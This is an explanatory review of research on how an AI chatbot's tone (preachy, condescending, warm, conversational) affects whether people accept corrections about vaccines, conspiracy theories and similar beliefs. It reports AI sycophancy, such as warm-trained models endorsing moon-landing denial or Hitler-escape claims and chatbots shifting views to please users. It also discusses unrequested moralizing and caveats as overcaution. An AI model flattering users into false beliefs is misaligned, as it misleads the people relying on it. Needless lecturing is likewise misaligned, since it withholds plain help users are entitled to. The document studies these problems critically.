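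The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group got nothing, and another spent at least three minutes reading their government's health materials. The other two spent at least three minutes chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was told to encourage vaccination and was given each parent's main reason for hesitating. The chatbot used its default style with one of these groups, often writing paragraphs and bullet points, while with the other it had to sound conversational and write no more than three sentences at a time.

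Parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate the child within a year, from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher each group scored than the group that got nothing. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health materials | 13.5 (*d* = 0.53) | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Default chatbot | 12.1 (*d* = 0.48) | 3.3* | 3.7* |
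| Conversational chatbot | 8.4 (*d* = 0.33) | 3.8 | 3.0* |

The conversational style did not help, and the chatbot that used it was at first less effective than the health materials. This is weak evidence that a casual tone puts parents off, because the two chatbots also differed in length. The default chatbot wrote an average of 821 words per parent, while the conversational one wrote 373. The gap between the two chatbots was also only 3.7 points, and each estimate was uncertain by more than 4 points either way.

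The health materials had a statistically significant effect after 45 days, but neither chatbot did. *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, Scheffler's university article about the trial, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the effect of the web page "actually lasted longer". The evidence for that is only weak. The default chatbot's effect at 45 days narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = .053), and it was only 2.2 points smaller than that of the health materials, a difference that could easily be chance. More parents also dropped out partway through the chatbot sessions (39 and 33) than in the other two groups (9 and 11), which makes the comparison less reliable.

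No group reported clearly more vaccinations. The trial could have missed a modest effect because it recruited fewer parents than planned, relatively few children had been vaccinated by day 45, and appointments take time to arrange.

Sehgal and colleagues then analyzed what the chatbots had said. Parents ended with higher intentions to vaccinate when their conversations relied more on evidence, trusted experts and the protection of other people. Affirmation, a motivational interviewing technique, was also linked with higher intentions. Parents whose conversations contained more active listening and personalized empathy ended with lower intentions. The researchers warn that they can't separate the chatbot's approach from the parent's motivation. A parent with more objections gives the chatbot more worries to listen to, so the extra empathy may reflect the parent's reluctance rather than cause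 it.

### A chatbot that led to more appointments

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, found an effect on behavior. They randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province to two weeks' access to a chatbot or to the usual local health promotion. Of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group, 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or made an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the 1,377 parents in the comparison group. Most of these were appointments, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the comparison group had received a dose.

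The results differed sharply by outcome:

- Parents with the chatbot scored 0.7 points higher on a 10-point test of knowledge about HPV and its vaccine, after adjustment. They also got better at recognizing false rumors, which is the closest any of the three trials came to measuring acceptance.
- About 49% of them consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the other parents.
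- Their willingness to vaccinate and their confidence in the vaccine did not improve more than the other parents' did.

The chatbot corrected some beliefs and prompted some action without making parents more willing on average. About 70% of parents in each group already said they were willing. The obstacles were often practical, since families had to pay for the vaccine and the most popular version was scarce. LSHTM's *New AI chatbot for parents improves HPV vaccine uptake* reports the researchers' view that cost, waiting times and uneven access often matter more than hesitancy. A chatbot can raise vaccination by telling parents who are already willing where to book.

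The trial and the one by Sehgal and colleagues tested different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Hou and colleagues compared their chatbot with usual care and sent parents a link to it every four days. The reminders alone might have led some parents to book. A leaflet with the same reminders might have worked as well, but the trial had no such group. Sehgal and colleagues gave parents a single short session and counted vaccinations, not appointments.

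Getting parents to vaccinate their children against HPV is hard by any method. *Multilevel Targets for Promoting Pediatric HPV Vaccination* (2025) reviewed 34 studies of programs aimed at parents, most of which tried to change knowledge and attitudes. Sixteen found that vaccination improved, six had mixed results and twelve found no improvement.

Hou and colleagues' chatbot also had two personas, an "expert" that gave detailed, professional answers with references and a "nurse" that was warm and empathetic. Among parents who used the nurse, 9.6% vaccinated or booked, compared with 5.2% of those who used only the expert. Hou and colleagues conclude that the nurse was more effective. But parents chose which persona to use, and the nurse group included those who had tried both, who were probably more interested in the vaccine to begin with.

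### A chatbot trained in motivational interviewing

Li and colleagues tested motivational interviewing by chatbot with 177 adults in Hong Kong who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Half took a five-week online course in which the chatbot, Auricle, discussed each lesson with them using the method's four stages. The other half received weekly messages with links to government websites.

The trial found no difference between the two groups in how vaccine hesitancy, its main outcome, changed over time. But readiness to be vaccinated improved more with the chatbot (*d* = 0.52 at the end of the course), as did trust in the government's information about the vaccine (*d* = 0.54).

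The positive results warrant caution because they were secondary outcomes, and Li and colleagues report removing the "30% top outliers" before the analysis, which is a lot of data to discard. The participants were also unusual for hesitant people. About 78% had already had three doses, since the trial accepted people who had been vaccinated only because an employer, school or government required it. Their reluctance may have had more to do with the mandate than with any false belief, and a patient, unargumentative chatbot might suit them better than it would suit the parent.

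### Whether the trials isolate tone

None of the chatbot comparisons changed the tone and kept everything else the same.

| Comparison | What differed besides tone |
|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues: default vs. conversational chatbot | Amount of text, layout and number of exchanges |
| Sehgal and colleagues: chatbots vs. health materials | Content, personalization and the chance to ask questions |
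| Hou and colleagues: chatbot vs. usual care | Access to information and regular reminders |
| Hou and colleagues: nurse vs. expert persona | Detail, references and which parents chose each one |
| Li and colleagues: course and chatbot vs. web links | Structured lessons, guided discussion and personal follow-up |

Sehgal and colleagues' comparison of two chatbots comes closest to testing the effect of tone, because the researchers assigned the style at random and used the same model with the same goal. Limiting both versions to the same number of words would have made it a much better test, but both chatbots would still have been polite. None of the trials included a chatbot that scolded parents, ordered them to book a vaccination or implied that they were ignorant, so the trials can't show how much less persuasive a preachy assistant would be.

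## Experiments with AI assistants

In experiments on other subjects, researchers have also varied how a chatbot talks. But they have mostly made it friendlier rather than ruder, and many measured whether people trusted it, not whether they believed what it said.

### Why a machine might be different

People might resent a lecture less when it comes from a machine. Contempt hurts because it shows what someone thinks of you, and people may assume that a chatbot has no opinion of them. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected people to accept corrections more readily from an AI than from a person. They reasoned that people show less reactance when a speaker has fewer human features, and worry less about looking foolish in front of a computer. Many people also assume that machines are neutral. American Republicans, for example,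 have rated fact-checks as less biased when researchers attributed them to AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, add that people may find it easier to admit a mistake privately to a program than to another person.

The opposite argument is that a machine has no standing to judge. A pediatrician who tells a parent "you must book the appointment" has trained for years and can be held accountable for bad advice. An assistant has no child to vaccinate and gives up nothing by following its own advice, so its moral verdict may seem presumptuous or look like the opinion of the company that built it. Rudeness may also be more jarring from a chatbot because users expect it to be polite. Wording may also matter more in a chat. Sun and Wang (2026) point out in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* that people rely more on language when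 they can't see a face or hear a voice.

It's also possible that people respond to AI assistants much as they do to other people, in which case findings about human speakers should roughly apply to assistants too. Sun and Wang describe a long line of research in which people apply ordinary social habits to computers, and even respond to a computer's compliments much as they would to a person's.

Earlier work with robots and other devices is mixed on whether machines that seem more social provoke more reactance. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) cites an experiment on diet in which commands provoked more reactance as plain text than from a robot that also used non-verbal cues. It also cites research on sustainability in which machines that seemed more like social beings provoked more reactance, especially when they used controlling language.

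### Affirming, neutral and condescending debunkers

The most direct test of a preachy AI comes from David Rand, a Cornell University professor who has co-written several studies of AI and conspiracy theories. Rand told The Wall Street Journal about new experiments in which an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs in an affirming, neutral or condescending way. The affirming and neutral versions worked equally well. The condescending version was "somewhat less effective", but only when people knew they were talking to an AI. When the researchers told people they were talking to an expert, condescension didn't reduce the effect on belief but made them less interested in talking.

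Rand gave no numbers and said the experiments were not yet written up. "Somewhat less effective" could therefore mean that condescension reduced the effect by a tenth or by nearly half. Rand also didn't quote the condescending messages, so it's unclear whether they were mildly patronizing or openly insulting.

Even so, these experiments measured belief, used participants who held the false belief themselves, and had the speaker address them directly, a combination that the research on human speakers mostly lacks. In the milk experiment, by contrast, participants were only onlookers. Rand's account therefore gives some support to the idea that users accept less of what an assistant tells them when it talks down to them. In that account, condescension weakened the correction but did not make it backfire, since the condescending AI still reduced conspiracy beliefs.

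The contrast between the AI and the expert is less certain. Suppose condescension reduced belief change by 4 points with the AI and 2 points with the expert, and only the 4-point reduction was statistically significant. A researcher could accurately report that condescension had a significant effect only with the AI, yet the 2-point difference between the reductions might easily be due to chance. To show that people mind condescension more from an AI, the researchers would have to test that difference directly, and Rand didn't mention whether they had.

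If the contrast is real, it is evidence that people can feel looked down on by a machine. People may tolerate arrogance from an expert because they think the expert has earned it. They may also be so used to agreeable chatbots that a rude one seems faulty or set up by someone with an agenda. Rand's short description fits any of these explanations.

Losing interest in talking may matter as much as losing belief. Rand reported this loss of interest for supposed experts, but users could easily react to an assistant in the same way. Researchers pay participants to finish a conversation, but a user at home can close the app after the first insult. An experiment in which nearly everyone reads to the end could therefore understate the effect of condescension in practice.

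### What changes a conspiracy believer's mind

Rand's earlier work with Thomas Costello and Gordon Pennycook gives a better idea of what an AI needs to change a belief. In 2024 they reported that conversations with an AI made people less confident in conspiracy theories. To find out why, they ran two more experiments with a total of 2,193 US adults, reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained their reasons. An AI model condensed this into one statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) before and after the conversation.

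In the first experiment, 1,290 people talked with OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

| Version | What the researchers did | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Had the AI argue against the theory with evidence | 10.9 points |
| Debate | Presented the conversation to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Open persuasion | Warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
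| Information only | Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Brief | Told the AI to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| No facts | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts differed clearly from the baseline. In the baseline group, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6, so most participants still thought their theory was more likely true than false.

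No version was preachy. The debate version came closest to a confrontation, but the researchers changed only how they described the conversation, not how the AI argued. The experiment could also have missed a fairly large effect. Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 to 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect, so if a preachy version had reduced the benefit by a quarter, the researchers would probably have found no clear difference. The results for the debate version are compatible with anything from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 4.9.

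The results suggest that an AI can correct people without being especially friendly. Costello and colleagues had another model rate how much the AI's first message in each conversation tried to build rapport, for example by validating the participant or finding shared values. When the researchers told the AI to inform or to be brief, it tried much less to build rapport (1.42 and 1.12 standard deviations less, respectively) but rebutted people's claims almost as thoroughly, and belief fell at least as far as in the baseline group. Rand similarly reports that an affirming debunker did no better than a neutral one. But neither result shows that an assistant can safely be rude, because leaving out compliments is not the same as insulting people.

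The version without facts is the closest to moralizing. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of conversations, the AI used its first message to ask the participant to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of the September 11 attacks. In 19%, it raised the harm the theory might do to those people or to the believer. Belief fell by only 3.8 points. Some of that drop may not have been due to persuasion, because belief also fell by 1.4 points among people in the second experiment who chatted about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs.

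An appeal to conscience is therefore a poor substitute for evidence. For an assistant that gives the right facts and then adds a sermon, the question that matters is whether the appeal does any harm when it accompanies evidence. Costello and colleagues provide only correlational evidence on this. Messages that talked more about harm and empathy went with slightly smaller falls in belief (0.8 points for each standard deviation), a link that could easily be chance. A more flexible analysis found a small negative link that was statistically significant. Messages with more factual rebuttal went with falls that were 4.9 points larger.

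Trust in AI was also linked to belief change, but not very strongly. Costello and colleagues combined one of the new experiments with their two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people. Each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale went with about 2.1 points more belief change. People whose trust was well below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than a comparison group. If a condescending tone lowered trust by a full point, and if the link between trust and belief change is causal, the tone would reduce belief change by about 2 points through trust. A reduction of that size would fit the description "somewhat less effective" and would be too small for most of these experiments to detect.

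In the second experiment, with 903 people, a single message tailored to the participant's theory reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation. A parent who asks one question and reads one answer might therefore get most of the benefit of a full conversation.

These results concern factual claims, and facts seem to do less to change attitudes. Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, compared several chatbots that discussed refugees. Among 554 people in the UK, a chatbot that corrected misconceptions raised support for helping refugees by only 1.1 percentage points more than a chat about daily life, a difference that could easily be chance. A chatbot that encouraged empathy raised support by 3.6 points, and one that had people play the part of a refugee raised it by 9.7. Among 250 people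 in Kenya, however, factual corrections raised support by 6.9 points and the empathetic chatbot by 5.6. The chatbots differed in what they talked about as well as how, and the study measured attitudes and support for policies, not belief in a particular fact. Still, the UK results are a reason not to assume that correcting a false belief also changes how people feel.

### Knowing that the speaker is an AI

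If people respond differently to a machine, changing the supposed author of a message should change its effect. Boissin and colleagues tested this by having 955 people each talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and they gave the model either a neutral tone or a more human-like one.

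Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other claims. Neither the label, the tone, nor any combination of the two made a clear difference to belief. In the expert group, 21% later wrote that they suspected an AI, but leaving them out didn't change the result.

This is evidence that an accurate answer works about as well from a machine as from a person when both are civil. It is weak evidence about lecturing, because a human-like tone isn't a preachy one. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the finding didn't mean the source never matters, and that the team planned to test an AI that people distrusted or that behaved in ways likely to provoke resistance.

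Ballot and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a more sensitive subject and got a different result. They recruited 554 people in the US and UK who had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Some debated the theory with a chatbot labeled as an AI. Others debated it with the same chatbot but thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A comparison group chatted about the fire department.

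Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and 12.9 points with the human label, and rose by 0.8 points in the comparison group. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better. Participants also rated the supposed AI as less neutral than the supposed human (*d* = 0.52), more threatening to their freedom (*d* = 0.26) and more threatening to their self-image (*d* = 0.24). These ratings are the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about impartial machines.

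Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI when their health is at stake, and that opinion of chatbots may have soured between the two studies. Another possible explanation is that they had a second model reword the chatbot's messages under both labels so that it could pass for a person, which made the messages less polite and less careful to avoid conflict. A blunt message might seem normal from a journalist but jarring from a chatbot. That would match Rand's account, in which a bad tone did harm only when people knew the speaker was an AI.

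Ballot and colleagues consider this unlikely, because Boissin and colleagues used similar rewording and found that it didn't matter which label went with it. A polite version under each label would have tested this directly. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. Those who remained may have been more trusting in general, which could have made the human label look better than it was.

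Users of ChatGPT or Claude know they are talking to an AI, so only the results with the AI label apply to them. The studies consistently found that people who knew they were talking to an AI still became less convinced of a false belief, even on a subject as divisive as COVID-19.

### When the AI seems to take sides

A preachy answer could also make an assistant seem politically biased, which would damage its credibility even if no one felt insulted. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment on the effect of perceived bias with 2,144 Americans. Each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits reduce a country's wealth, and discussed it with ChatGPT. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored sources aligned with the party they opposed.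 The strongest version of the warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 points among those who saw the strongest one. The strongest warning thus reduced the correction by 28%. Among people who had agreed strongly with the belief, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% who saw the strongest one. That warning also slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots (*d* = 0.10) and made people less willing to have such a conversation again (*d* = 0.20).

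This is the clearest evidence from the chatbot studies that damaging an AI's credibility can make people less likely to accept its corrections. The researchers assigned the warnings at random, so the result doesn't depend on a correlation between trust and belief. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, a warning lowered trust in a flattering chatbot but left it just as influential. One possible reason for the difference is that people didn't much want to resist a chatbot that sided with them, whereas a warning of bias gave people who disagreed with ChatGPT a reason to keep their view.

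In the transcripts, people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, which resembles the counterarguing that reactance researchers measure. They didn't become clearly more dismissive.

The experiment didn't vary tone, and a photograph of Altman with a political opponent is a stronger cue than a single "should". But moral language could plausibly have a similar effect when the subject is divisive. A parent who reads that refusing vaccines is selfish might decide the assistant is on the other side.

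### Commands from a chatbot

Cox and colleagues came closest to testing controlling language from a chatbot. They asked 158 Americans to imagine that they were about to do something they had been advised against, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure or flying instead of taking a train. After participants told the chatbot their plan, it responded in one of three styles:

- **Direct:** "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese."
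- **Polite:** "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal".
- **Hesitant:** the chatbot let its disapproval slip before correcting itself, as in "you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle".

Participants then rated the message on seven-point scales.

| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 |
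| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 |
| Hesitant | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 |

The direct chatbot made people feel more threatened (*d* = 0.77) and angrier (*d* = 0.70) than the polite one did. The difference in threat is at least as large as the one Richards and colleagues found between "You MUST" and "Please choose". People can evidently feel ordered around by a machine, even though it has no power over them. However, the ratings were low in every group, so the direct chatbot caused only mild irritation.

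The hesitant chatbot said "um" but still showed its disapproval, and it provoked about as much anger as the direct one. Some participants found the polite chatbot boring.

None of these results show whether people accepted accurate information, because "persuasiveness" was only their opinion of how convincing the message was. The chatbot was also giving advice rather than correcting a false belief, and participants were only imagining that they had wanted the pizza. The polite messages sometimes included a reason, such as that vegetables might be healthier, while the direct ones often gave only an instruction. People may therefore have found "You should not use a hosepipe" unconvincing because it gave no reason.

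### Praise, support and warmth

Sun and Wang had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral in tone. The chatbot also either shifted its position to match the user's, which researchers call sycophancy, or kept giving a balanced view. Participants rated how much they trusted the chatbot, how authentic it seemed and how much reactance they felt, but Sun and Wang didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

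People felt more reactance when the chatbot kept to a balanced view than when it shifted toward their own. The chatbot hadn't ordered or insulted anybody, so failing to agree was enough to cause it. A low reactance score is therefore a poor goal for an assistant, which could achieve one by telling a parent who is mistaken about autism that she is right.

Praise raised trust by making the chatbot seem more like a social being. But when the chatbot both complimented users and changed its view to match theirs, they found it less authentic and trusted it less. When it changed its view in a neutral tone, they found it more authentic and trusted it more. Users seem to notice heavy flattery, but may mistake a chatbot neutrally giving in to them for an honest change of mind. A neutral tone therefore doesn't guarantee honesty, and high trust doesn't show that an answer is correct.

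In *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, a University of Washington thesis, Su studied trust and willingness to follow advice. 227 Americans read about a woman who asks a chatbot about either a security alert or wearing a mask on the bus. The chatbot gave the same advice in either a precise or a supportive style. The supportive style made people feel that the chatbot cared, but the precise style did little to make it seem more competent.

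In both situations, competence predicted following the advice better than feeling cared for did. Feeling cared for predicted it only when the risk was low. If that holds for vaccines, a frightened parent may want an assistant that knows the evidence more than one that sounds kind. These are correlations, though, and Anna's age changed along with the risk. She was in her sixties or seventies when the risk was high and a college student when it was low. Participants were also reading someone else's conversation, and neither style was unpleasant.

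Warmth can even make an assistant less convincing. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK to judge a fictional plan for flood barriers. Participants read an expert assessment that recommended setting aside money for risks, then talked to an AI that argued the experts were exaggerating. Every version of the AI used the same arguments, but the warm version added a greeting, praise such as "Great question" and emojis. Some versions also explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

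The plain version lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal references alone reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but the version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis made the assistant seem less competent and that personal references clashed with a neutral tone, but they didn't test either explanation. The separate effects of warmth and personal references were also no longer statistically significant after they controlled for the length and readability of the answers.

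The AI's tone changed how confident people felt, but made no clear difference to their trust or decisions. In each group, between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the experts' budget went on to reject it. The experiment can't show whether warmth helps people accept accurate information, because the city and its flood barriers were invented and neither the experts nor the AI had the right answer.

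## How an assistant can correct people without lecturing or giving way

An assistant that has to tell a parent something unwelcome can fail by lecturing her, or by softening the answer until the correction disappears. The condescending answer about the MMR vaccine is an example of lecturing. An over-softened answer might read: "That's such a thoughtful question, and lots of parents feel the same. People have different views about vaccines and autism, and you know your child best." None of that is strictly false, but it doesn't tell her whether the vaccine causes autism.

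If the aim is for users to accept accurate information, giving way is usually worse than lecturing, because even a pleasant answer can't persuade them of a correction it leaves out. In Rand's experiments, a condescending AI still made people less convinced of conspiracy theories.

Giving way is also common on some subjects. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Anthropic found sycophancy in 38% of the conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. An assistant can rarely cite large-scale data, such as 2.5 million health records, on either subject.

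### What developers ask for

Developers train assistants partly on the judgments of paid raters, who compare or score answers. In 2025, Business Insider reported that raters on projects for Google and Meta had instructions to flag preachy answers. Such instructions work only if raters can tell a preachy answer from one that is merely unwelcome. If they mark down every answer that contradicts the user, the model will learn to stop contradicting people.

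The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published instructions for its models, gives examples of answers the company doesn't want (OpenAI, 2025). In one, a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, and the reply calls adoption the better choice and lists ethical reasons. OpenAI comments that an "overly moralistic tone might alienate those considering breeders for valid reasons". In another, a user asks whether it's okay to celebrate Independence Day. OpenAI wants a cheerful yes, and objects to a reply that turns into a lesson about the nation's failings and the need for activism.

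In the same version, OpenAI also warned against giving way. Where there was no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, it wanted a straight answer "without resorting to false neutrality or excessive qualifications". If a user asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model was supposed to say yes, not call the question complex. It could explain that a theory had no evidence behind it, but it wasn't supposed to condemn the theory wholesale or try to persuade the user. Ruling out persuasion probably doesn't make corrections much less effective. When Costello and colleagues told an AI to inform people instead of persuading them, belief in conspiracy theories fell about as much as when it tried to persuade them.

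OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published by OpenAI, describes reorganizing the Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style guidance. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should now adapt its style to what people prefer, but approaching questions objectively remains a stronger default. Users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, connects this rule to growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users.

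Under the revised Spec, the parent's preferences can change how the assistant talks to her about the vaccine, but not what it tells her. The boundary between style and substance isn't always clear, though. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that OpenAI removed instructions to "love humanity" and "be curious" as if they were matters of style.

Mowshowitz also quotes a new passage describing both failures. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" lets people down when they most need its judgment, and one that privately decides what someone really wants undermines their agency and risks paternalism. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user might regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

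Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. The constitution lists needless caveats and unrequested lecturing or moralizing as failures of over-caution. Anthropic also wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and to state clear evidence plainly even when some people won't welcome it.

These documents describe what the companies want, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully comply. They also discourage lecturing for reasons beyond persuasion. Even if a preachy tone had no effect on belief, a company could object to lecturing because it is disrespectful or because users who never asked for moral guidance have no use for it.

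### The risk of training for friendliness

An obvious remedy for a preachy assistant is to train it to be nicer. In *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe retraining five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama, to sound warmer and more empathetic. Their method was similar to the one many companies use. They then compared the warm and original versions on more than 400,000 answers to questions about medicine, false information and conspiracy theories.

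Models trained to be warm made 10% to 30% more mistakes. The study's 2025 preprint gives the increase in percentage points, which would mean that a model with 10 wrong answers in 100 before the training had 20 to 40 after it. The warm models were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

Many of the mistakes were ones a person might make to keep the peace. When asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real, an original model said yes and called the evidence overwhelming. Its warm counterpart said it was important to acknowledge "lots of differing opinions". Another warm model told a user who thought Hitler had escaped to Argentina that many people believed this and that declassified documents supported it.

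*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) examines whether the retraining had simply damaged the models. The warm models did almost as well as the originals on two standard tests of ability and refused harmful requests at similar rates. The researchers also retrained some models to be colder, and these were as accurate as the originals or more so, which suggests that warmth caused the errors rather than retraining alone.

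The tendency to agree with false beliefs was strongest when users expressed sadness. That is worrying in the parent's case, because developers would most want an assistant to comfort someone who is frightened. Ibrahim points out that people also struggle to be very friendly while telling someone a hard truth, so a model that learns warmth from human writing may also learn the evasions that often come with it.

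The study measured what models wrote, not how readers responded. Coldness is also different from condescension, so the result doesn't support contempt. It does show that developers can't assume a change in a model's tone will leave its factual accuracy unchanged.

### Conversational receptiveness and H.E.A.R.

Conversational receptiveness, or showing that one has considered the other person's view, is a more specific target than warmth. Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and others identified the wording that conveys it in 2020, and Minson teaches it as a method called H.E.A.R. She also co-wrote the study of meat-eaters' opinions of vegetarians and the work by Isley and colleagues that the examples below come from.

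| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| **H**edge claims | "in some cases" |
| **E**mphasize agreement | "We both care about" |
| **A**cknowledge the other perspective | "I can see how, from your perspective" |
| **R**eframe to the positive | "Let's look for an approach that" |

The first step, hedging, is a problem when an assistant is correcting a fact. Wu and colleagues found that hedging made an AI's answers less convincing. It can also misstate the evidence, as in "The MMR vaccine may not cause autism," which follows the method. Hedging suits a disagreement about politics or a quarrel between friends, where nobody can be certain.

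An assistant can be receptive without hedging facts, and the way Isley and colleagues score receptiveness shows why. A language model rates a text from 0 to 4 on each of ten features, and the score is a weighted sum of these ratings minus a constant. The researchers chose the weights that best reproduced people's ratings of 2,860 texts.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Inviting the other person to say more | +0.179 |
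| Acknowledging their perspective | +0.130 |
| Emphasizing agreement | +0.117 |
| Hedging | +0.107 |
| Reframing to the positive | +0.042 |
| Explicit disagreement ("I disagree") | −0.084 |
| Negation ("That's not true") | −0.103 |
| Belittling words ("You're just overreacting") | −0.118 |
| Confrontational questions | −0.122 |
| Hostility, contempt or insults | −0.351 |

Adding the maximum amount of hedging, such as "perhaps" and "it seems", to an answer that has none raises its score by 4 × 0.107, or about 0.43 points. Removing the maximum amount of contempt, such as insults, raises it by 4 × 0.351, or about 1.40 points, which is over three times as much. Asking what worries the reader also raises the score more than hedging does.

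The weights describe patterns in texts that people had already written, so they don't prove that changing one feature would change a reader's impression by that amount. Using the score as a goal is also dangerous, because telling someone that a claim is false counts as negation, which lowers the score. A developer who trained an assistant to maximize the score would be rewarding it for not saying that claims are false.

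### Why receptiveness can look like sycophancy

Developers need a test to tell whether an assistant gives way, but politeness affects the results of some of the usual tests. Isley and colleagues examined four signs of what researchers call social sycophancy: validating the user's feelings or views, phrasing advice as an optional suggestion, accepting the user's framing of the situation, and being more positive than a comparison answer. Each answer got one point for each sign it showed.

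They applied this score to answers given to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong, counting only answers that said yes. Reddit commenters wrote some of the answers, and four language models wrote the rest. Answers that scored higher for social sycophancy were also more receptive, with a correlation of 0.64. The pattern held for the human comments and for each model separately.

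Language models supplied both scores, so some of the correlation could come from the models' shared quirks. The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence. When the researchers had a model make the human comments more receptive, almost every rewrite counted as validating or as more positive, though nearly all kept the verdict that the user was in the wrong. A comment can therefore look sycophantic while still telling the user they were wrong.

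Manner and judgment can vary independently. Applied to the parent who suspects that the MMR vaccine causes autism, the possibilities look like this:

| | Keeps its judgment | Gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive | "It makes sense to check. The MMR vaccine does not cause autism." | "It makes sense to worry. The vaccine could well be the cause." |
| Dismissive | "No, and a little reading would have told you so." | "Fine, maybe it does." |

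A test that penalizes the phrase "it makes sense" would mark down both receptive answers and miss the curt answer that gives way. Isley and colleagues call the combination in the top left "receptive independence" and argue that developers should aim for it.

Validation can still do harm despite the overlap. The researchers warn that warmth or tact can hide an important conclusion or reinforce a false belief. A parent who skims "I completely understand why you feel that way" may take it as agreement, even if a correction follows.

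### Whether people prefer receptive answers

Isley and colleagues then asked 200 Americans to compare original answers with receptive rewrites. For each of five posts drawn at random from a set of 100, participants first said whether the writer was in the wrong, then saw the two answers side by side without knowing which was the rewrite. Both answers said the writer was in the wrong, and they were nearly the same length on average. Half of the originals were human comments and half came from language models.

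Participants rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 7. They also said which answer the writer would be more likely to listen to, and which of the two commenters they would rather ask about a problem of their own. They answered those two questions on a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to +2 (definitely the receptive version).

| Advantage of the receptive version | Human originals | Model originals |
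|---|---|---|
| Quality | +1.50 | +0.13 |
| More likely to be listened to | +1.00 | +0.24 |
| Preferred for one's own problem | +0.99 | +0.20 |

Participants who thought the writer was in the wrong preferred the receptive versions of the human comments slightly more strongly, with a quality difference of 1.66 points. This suggests that people didn't prefer those versions just because they sided with the writer.

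Reddit comments can be harsh, and one in the collection ends by telling a parent to grow up. The models' answers were already more receptive than the human ones, by 1.4 standard deviations on average, which left less to improve. The more receptive the original was, the less people preferred the rewrite. A developer whose assistant is already civil should therefore expect only a small gain from making it more receptive.

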